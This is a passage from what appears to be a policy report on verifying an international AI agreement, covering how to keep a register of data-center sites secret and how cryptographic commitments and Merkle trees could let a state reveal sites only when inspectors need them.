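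Governments can also spy on an inspectorate without recruiting anyone. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that the United States had intercepted phone calls between the IAEA's director and Iranian diplomats. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 listed the agency as a target of American electronic surveillance. In 2012 hackers stole information from an old IAEA server and published the contact details of experts who had worked with the agency. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them with hacking equipment in a car near the headquarters of the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague.

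These cases suggest that an AI inspectorate would have to defend itself against the world's best intelligence services, including those of its most important members. AI agents have since made hacking faster and cheaper. The safest place for the addresses of State A's twenty-five small sites would be a computer with no network connection, or paper in a safe.

A hacker could also change the register. *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information*, the IAEA's guidance for governments, treats unauthorized changes to information as a danger, as well as disclosure. If someone deleted one of State A's declared sites, the next inspectors to find the building would think they had caught a violation. State A could also tamper with the register itself, adding its five hidden sites after a counterpart had spotted one. An offline copy with a separate custodian would let the inspectorate detect either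 change.

### Rules for an AI inspectorate

The first decision is whom to hire. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency tells a state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state can refuse. The Additional Protocol treats a state's silence for three months as consent. State A could use such a rule to keep out citizens of its main rival, but the rival would then have less reason to believe the results. The veto can also weaken inspections. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to it.

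One solution is to let State A refuse individual inspectors, up to a yearly limit. The inspectorate should also pay its own inspectors, unlike UNSCOM, and every member state should make leaking a crime under its own law, as Germany proposed for the IAEA. Criminal penalties would do little to stop a government from ordering a leak, but they would discourage inspectors from selling addresses.

Splitting the register would limit what any one person could leak. Five teams of four inspectors could each hold the addresses for one of State A's regions, while a central office held chip counts and serial numbers for the whole country, with sites identified only by code number. The central staff could look for missing or duplicated chips without knowing where any site was, so citizens of rival powers could work there with less risk. With twenty inspectors, the chance of a leak would still be about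 10% a year, but one leak would expose five small sites instead of twenty-five. The inspectorate would have to send each report of a suspicious building to the right regional team, and rarely move inspectors between teams, because each inspector who moved would learn another five addresses.

State A could go further and keep the addresses in its own reading room, leaving only the code numbers at the inspectorate. A break-in at the inspectorate's headquarters would then reveal no locations. But State A would see when inspectors came to read, and perhaps which pages they opened. If they asked for Region 3 the day after a counterpart reported a building there, State A could take that as a warning and start moving its hidden chips. Inspectors should therefore visit on a fixed schedule and copy out a whole region each time they need part of one, although these copies would bring back some of the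 risk of a break-in revealing locations.

Another weakness of the reading room is that State A controls access to it, so it could lock the inspectors out or replace the register between visits. Keeping a sealed duplicate in a neutral country or an encrypted copy in escrow would help with both problems.

Access logs would make a leak easier to investigate, though they would not prevent one. The inspectorate would record who opened each page and when, and an independent auditor would hold a copy that inspectorate staff could not alter. State A should not see the logs immediately, because they show what inspectors are interested in. If State A later claimed that the inspectorate had leaked an address, the auditor could at least find out how many people had read it. The logs would not help identify an inspector who leaked an address remembered from a visit.

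### The cost of one leak to State A

Before a leak, a rival with the search record assumed above would have found all fifteen of State A's larger sites and seven or eight of the small ones. About 175,000 declared chips, or 10% of State A's capacity, would be at sites the rival hadn't found. A full leak would reveal those sites too, leaving all the declared chips vulnerable to a strike on every site. The rival would also learn from the register that there were no more declared sites to look for, which it couldn't have learned from a public statement that State A was in compliance.

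If someone posted the list online, terrorist groups would get the small sites' addresses too.

State A could not make the addresses secret again. It could only build new sites for the 250,000 chips, which need about 250 MW. At an assumed $10 million per megawatt for buildings and equipment, excluding chips, the new sites would cost $2.5 billion. Satellite images would start to reveal the new buildings too.

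A rival whose own search finds 30% of the remaining small sites each year erodes State A's secrecy faster than a 10% annual chance of a leak does, although a leak would expose everything at once. The draft AI treaty would give the United States and China the full register from the start. Even an imperfect inspectorate would protect the small sites better than this would, especially in the first few years.

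A leak could also end the inspections. State A might shut the inspectors out, as Iran did. If it was hiding chips, it would have a motive to accuse the inspectorate of a leak even when nothing had leaked. An independent commission, which was Korea's idea, could help by examining the access logs and the allegedly leaked documents while inspections continued with different staff. State A might reasonably be allowed to withhold new addresses during the investigation, but it should still have to open the sites it had already declared.

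## Cryptographic commitments opened at inspection

An inspectorate that holds State A's full list has to keep it secret for as long as the sites are in use. State A could instead use cryptography to bind itself to a complete list on the first day, then reveal each address only when inspectors needed it.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a system of this kind for North Korea. The United States wanted a full declaration of North Korea's nuclear weapons, materials and facilities, but North Korea did not want to hand over a document that could serve as a target list if the talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would write the complete declaration, keep it at home, and give the United States a single number short enough to fit on a slip of paper. Whenever North Korea later disclosed a site, the United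 States could use the number to check that the site had been in the declaration from the start. The talks broke down at a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, and no government has publicly adopted the system.

### Sealed inventories before North Korea

The idea goes back at least to 1990, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating limits on tanks, aircraft and other conventional weapons. Garwin (1990), in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, suggested that every battalion send the other side an encrypted list of its equipment each day. Inspectors would pick a battalion, receive the readable version of only that battalion's list, and compare it with the equipment in the field. The lists for 60,000 weapons would have come to about 6 megabytes a day, a manageable amount even then.

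The US National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a 2005 study on monitoring, applied the idea to warheads. Governments won't exchange detailed inventories until they trust each other, but they need the details to build that trust. Exchanging sealed inventories can solve this problem. It also forces a government to decide whether to lie before it knows which entries inspectors will open. Fetter (2003), in *Stockpile declarations*, had proposed opening national totals first, then figures for each type and facility, and later a random sample of individual warheads. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, developed a forerunner of the North Korean design.

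### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns any file into a number of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. A hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, because finding a file that produces a given 256-bit hash would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Finding any two files that share a hash would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is also impractical.

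To make a commitment, State A writes a message m, such as "data center here, 10,000 chips", and adds a long random number r that it keeps secret. It then publishes

C = H(r, m),

where H is the hash function. At the opening, State A reveals r and m, and anyone can hash them again and compare the result with C. Until then, C gives away nothing about the message. State A can't change its story either, because it would need another message with the same hash.

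The National Academies also considered encrypting the entries. A rival could store an encrypted list and read the addresses if someone later broke the cipher. A hash made with a long enough random number avoids this risk because the addresses cannot be recovered from it. In the study's example, which combines 1,024 random bits with a 160-bit hash, any statement about a warhead could have produced the published hash, given the right random number, so even unlimited computing power could not identify the true statement. Hashes are therefore the better choice for data centers, whose addresses may stay useful to an attacker for decades.

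A breakthrough in mathematics could still help State A cheat. The 2005 example used the hash function SHA-1, in which the study reported no known flaw. Philippe and colleagues note that researchers have since produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A government that could do the same with its declaration might prepare two versions of an entry and open whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, so that a forger would have to break all of them.

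### One number for a whole map

State A could publish forty separate commitments, one per site, but that would reveal how many sites it had. It would also have to open all forty to prove that a particular building was not on the list.

A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, solves both problems. Take a map with four squares. State A commits to the contents of every square, including the empty ones, which gives four hashes, h₁ to h₄. It combines them in pairs and publishes only the last result, called the root:

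root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) ).

State A opens square 4 by revealing the square's contents and random number, along with h₃ and H(h₁, h₂). A checker computes h₄, combines it with h₃, combines the result with H(h₁, h₂), and compares the outcome with the root. The checker learns nothing about the other three squares.

For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues laid a grid over the area between 37.5° and 43.5° north and 124° and 131° east. With points one minute apart, the precision that START I used for silos, the grid has

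(7 × 60) × (6 × 60) = 151,200 points.

Each point has an 18-bit key. The first nine bits give its distance in minutes from the western edge of the grid, and the other nine give its distance from the northern edge. The Yongbyon nuclear complex, at about 39°48′ north and 125°45′ east, is 105 minutes from the western edge and 222 from the northern edge, so its key in binary is 001101001 011011110. The key also gives the path through the tree from the root, where 0 means left and 1 means right. Yongbyon's eighteen bits lead to the only leaf, or endpoint, assigned to it.

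Every grid point has a leaf. North Korea would probably have had only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so the other leaves hold commitments to "nothing here". A map of a country the size of France would need about 420,000 points, which a computer can still process easily.

The outer layer of the message for a real site gives the facility's type, coordinates and status. It also contains a secret random number from the declaring state and another from the inspectors, which proves that the state wrote the entry after receiving the inspectors' number. It includes the hash of an inner message listing the weapons and nuclear material at the site. State A could use the same layers to reveal a site's address while keeping the chip count sealed until the inspectors arrived.

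### Opening one site

On a grid of this size, State A would open a site by revealing the site's message and eighteen hashes, one for each level of the tree. At 256 bits each, the hashes take up 576 bytes. The inspectors would then compute the root as in the four-square example, and the other sites would stay sealed.

State A would answer a challenge in the same way. If a counterpart spots a suspicious building, it submits the coordinates, which correspond to exactly one leaf, so State A can't choose a more convenient one to open. If the leaf contains a site, the building is declared and inspectors can visit it when its turn comes. If the leaf contains "nothing here", State A has proved that the building is undeclared and has to let inspectors see what is inside. The agreement would have to treat a refusal to open the leaf as a violation.

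A commitment therefore prevents State A from quietly adding a hidden site to the register after a counterpart has found the site, which State A could do if it kept the register in its own reading room.

State A could still hide an undeclared data center next to a declared one, because each North Korean grid point stands for an area of roughly 1.9 by 1.4 km and the leaf for that area would truthfully contain a site. Data centers are often built side by side. The simplest fix is to make the message list every building that holds chips, with its outline on a map. A finer grid would also work. North Korea's would have about 544 million points at one-second spacing, and Philippe and colleagues mention other cryptographic structures for grids too large to give every empty point its own data.

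### Why empty points need random numbers too

There are so few possible locations that an attacker can try them all. Suppose State A published forty hashes, each made from a site's grid point without a random number. An attacker could hash all 151,200 points in under a second on a laptop and look for the forty matches. If the hashes also included chip counts, trying every multiple of 1,000 chips up to 200,000 at every point would require about 30 million hashes, which would still take only seconds.

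Publishing only the root makes guessing harder, because the attacker has no individual hashes to test. But each opening reveals eighteen hashes that together cover every other point on the map. Without random numbers, every empty leaf would have the same hash, so the attacker could recognize which neighboring parts of the map were empty and search only the rest. Each further opening would divide the map into smaller pieces that were easier to search.

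Including a secret random number in each leaf, occupied or empty, prevents this. The inner messages also need their own secret random numbers, because otherwise anyone who knew a site's address could work out its chip count by trying every plausible count.

### Opening ten sites out of forty

Suppose State A puts its 50,000 extra chips in four of its declared sites, 12,500 at each, and understates those four entries. Inspectors open ten of the forty entries at random and count the chips at those sites. They miss the violation only if all four false entries are among the thirty that stay sealed, so their chance of catching at least one is

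1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%.

More openings improve the odds but expose more addresses. The last column leaves out the larger sites, which satellites can find anyway.

| Entries opened | Chance of catching a false one | Small sites exposed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 3 |
| 10 | 70% | 6 |
| 20 | 95% | 12 or 13 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 19 |

A clean result should raise a counterpart's confidence, but by how much depends on what it believed before. The National Academies give a formula for this. If P_c is the earlier probability that the state is complying and P is the chance that the inspections would catch it cheating, the new probability is

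P_c / [1 − P × (1 − P_c)].

After ten clean inspections, a counterpart that began 90% sure of State A's honesty would be about 97% sure, and one that began 50% sure would be 77% sure. Both figures cover only this way of cheating.

Inspectors could get more from the same exposure by opening all fifteen larger sites and six small ones chosen at random. They would be certain to catch any false entry at a larger site. If all four false entries were at small sites, they would have a 69% chance of catching at least one. But they would have to make twenty-one visits instead of ten.

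### Who chooses which sites to open

These odds depend on a random choice. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might prefer to set the order itself, starting with sites that were already known or less sensitive. Accepting that might be worthwhile to get talks started. But if State A set the order, it could leave its four false entries until last, and the first thirty-six inspections would find nothing wrong. Counterparts should therefore not treat successful inspections as evidence about the sealed sites if State A picked the order.

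The two sides can make a random choice even if neither trusts the other. Each commits to a random number, then both open their commitments and add the numbers. Neither can control the sum, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses coin-flip protocols like this in a system for monitoring data centers.

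The map is a poor tool for random selection because only one point in 3,780 would contain one of State A's sites, so State A would also need a numbered list of forty sealed entries from which inspectors could draw. The list would again reveal that State A has forty sites, unless it added dummy entries, which the National Academies suggest as a way to hide the total. Inspectors would then waste some draws on dummies. State A would also have to prove that the list and the map agreed. Otherwise, it could leave false map entries off the list so that inspectors never drew them.

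### Limiting challenges

Random openings test only whether the declared entries are correct. If State A had left five buildings out, inspectors could open all forty entries and find every one accurate. Counterparts would still need satellites, chip accounts and informants to find undeclared buildings, and a way to ask about any they found.

Each time State A answers "yes, that one is declared", it confirms the location of a data center. A rival allowed unlimited questions could ask about all 151,200 points and rebuild the whole list. If it used satellite images to rule out farms and forests, it might need only a few hundred questions.

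An agreement could limit the number of yes answers a counterpart receives each year, rather than the number of questions. Asking about a site that turned out to be a warehouse would then not count against the limit. The table assumes, as before, that the counterpart has a 30% chance of spotting each small site, declared or not, and that it asks in random order about the sites it has found until it reaches the limit.

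| Yes answers allowed | Chance of exposing an undeclared site |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 7 | 74% |
| No limit | 83% |

Three questions are probably too few unless the counterpart has other evidence about which buildings to ask about first. Seven, the limit in the START-like schedule, would sacrifice little detection but would let a persistent rival gradually confirm the small sites it found. State A would also need some protection against frivolous questions, because every "no" leads to an inspection, which a rival could use to look inside an ordinary factory. Requiring some evidence with each question would help.

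State A also learns from a challenge which building its counterpart has noticed, so inspectors should already be in the country when they name the site, as they were under START.

### Proving a total without opening the entries

State A could also abuse the map by declaring too much. It might list data centers at several hundred places where it could later hide chips, so that any building a counterpart spotted there would turn out to be declared. To rule this out, State A would have to show how many sites and chips its sealed entries contained.

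It could do so with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces others that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. State A would prove that it knew the forty messages behind its commitments, that no chip count was negative, and that

c₁ + c₂ + … + c₄₀ ≤ the permitted total,

where c₁ is the number of chips in the first entry, and so on. The rule against negative numbers matters because an entry of −50,000 would cancel out 50,000 chips elsewhere. For the map, the proof would also have to cover the leaves that claim to be empty, or State A could leave some of its entries out of the sum.

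*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes the closest working system. Whenever a warhead moved or went in for maintenance, its owner would send the other side a commitment to the new record and a proof that the change followed the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a plausible time. The software checks individual changes rather than totals and hides even the number of warheads, but a proof of a total would use the same kind of mathematics. Generating each proof took about 33 minutes on a rented server, and checking it took 23 milliseconds.

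Much of that time went into computing both an American and a Russian hash function, because neither government trusts the other's. A hash function designed for such proofs could cut the hashing work by a factor of more than 100. The two sides would also have to set up the proof system together, because a side that did it alone could keep secret values that would let it forge proofs.

Even a flawless proof covers only what State A has declared. If State A left out five sites, it could prove that its entries added up to 1.75 million chips while the country held 1.8 million. Perry and Zhukov accept that their system depends on accurate national databases. They argue that governments keep good records of warheads because a mistake could mean losing one, and that a fake second database would be risky to maintain. This argument is weaker for AI chips, because misplacing a few thousand is expensive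 but not catastrophic, and keeping two sets of books is a common fraud.

A proven total, like a published one, would help a rival judge how many sites it had yet to find. Fetter notes the same danger for warheads. State A could reduce this danger by proving a ceiling instead of an exact figure. Proof that State A had declared no more than sixty sites would leave a rival unsure whether it had found them all, while limiting false entries to twenty.

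### Checking chips without locating them

The same tools could make chip accounts more useful. State A could build another tree with a leaf for each chip's serial number instead of each place. An exporter that had sold chips to State A could then ask whether a particular chip was in the declaration, and State A could prove that it was without revealing the chip's location. The exporter could therefore ask about every chip it had sold.

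A variant called a sparse Merkle tree suits serial numbers because only a small fraction of the possible numbers would be in use. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025), a proposal for digital identity systems, describes a tree in which each possible key has its own leaf and unused keys have the value "false". The owner can therefore prove whether a given serial number is present or absent.

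If State A left its 50,000 hidden chips out of the tree, the exporter would find them missing. If it included them and assigned them to a declared site, inspectors at that site would find fewer chips than its entry listed. They could check a random sample of serial numbers there, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends for American export controls. Smuggled chips would escape this check, and so might chips made in State A, unless inspectors had access to the factory's records.

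Opening histories requires more care than opening serial numbers. Perry and Zhukov show how opening part of one warhead record can reveal the contents of an earlier one that is still sealed. If the opened record shows that a warhead underwent maintenance and did not travel, the earlier record must give the same location. Similarly, if State A opened the transfer history of a chip at one site, it might disclose the address of the site the chip came from.

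### Keeping the declaration up to date

The North Korean plan assumed a freeze, with no weapons moving between sites, so a single root could have lasted for years. State A's root would be out of date within weeks. For changing inventories, Philippe and colleagues suggest publishing a new signed commitment for each period. Each signature also covers a hash of the previous commitment, which ties the state to its whole history of declarations. If State A used new random numbers each time, every hash would change, and outsiders could not tell whether the declared information had changed.

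If a counterpart spotted a hidden building, State A might still add it to its next declaration and claim that it was new. START-style advance notice would rule out that excuse, and the old roots would help enforce the rule. In a dispute, State A would open the leaf for that location in an earlier declaration. If that leaf contained "nothing here" when the building was already full of running chips, the later entry would not help State A.

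Weekly roots would add almost no burden, since each is only 32 bytes long. Preparing accurate data every week would be much harder, judging by how poorly European operators handle annual reporting.

### Nearest equivalents for AI

Nobody appears to have published a detailed escrow scheme for lists of AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations, but their comparison lists no policy of sealing the registry.

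AI proposals that use similar cryptography mostly conceal what a data center does rather than where it is. Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every cable that carries information into or out of a data center and hashing all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind particular hashes and have a secure facility check it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a trusted data center that would rerun a sample of declared work and report only whether the results matched. Both methods require access to the building or its records.

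In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want states to declare their large-scale uses of AI chips, "preferably via confidentiality-preserving technologies". They treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that this search is still needed because methods that monitor declared chips can't rule out work in small secret data centers.

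An AI version would have to solve several problems that the North Korean design could mostly avoid, including crowded data-center districts, frequent chip deliveries and private owners who would have to supply the data. None of these looks impossible. But the existing software handles notional warhead records, and a government would want to see years of testing and attempted attacks before relying on such a system to protect its sites.

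### Openings are permanent

If an agreement collapsed, State A's unopened entries would stay sealed, which is the escrow's main advantage over the draft AI treaty's register. But State A could not reseal the entries it had opened, so routine inspections would gradually use up this protection.

Suppose counterparts see ten randomly chosen entries each year, and a rival also finds 30% of the remaining small sites by its own search.

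| Years | Small sites still unknown to the rival: search alone | Search and openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 18 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The escrow would therefore be most useful in the first few years, when the parties trust each other least and the agreement is most likely to fail.

State A could make the protection last longer by publishing the root but opening entries only to the inspectorate. Counterparts would learn whether the inspections had found a violation, but would get an address only through a successful challenge or a leak. A leak from the inspectorate would also expose fewer sites than if it held the full register, because after the first year it would know only about six of the twenty-five small sites.
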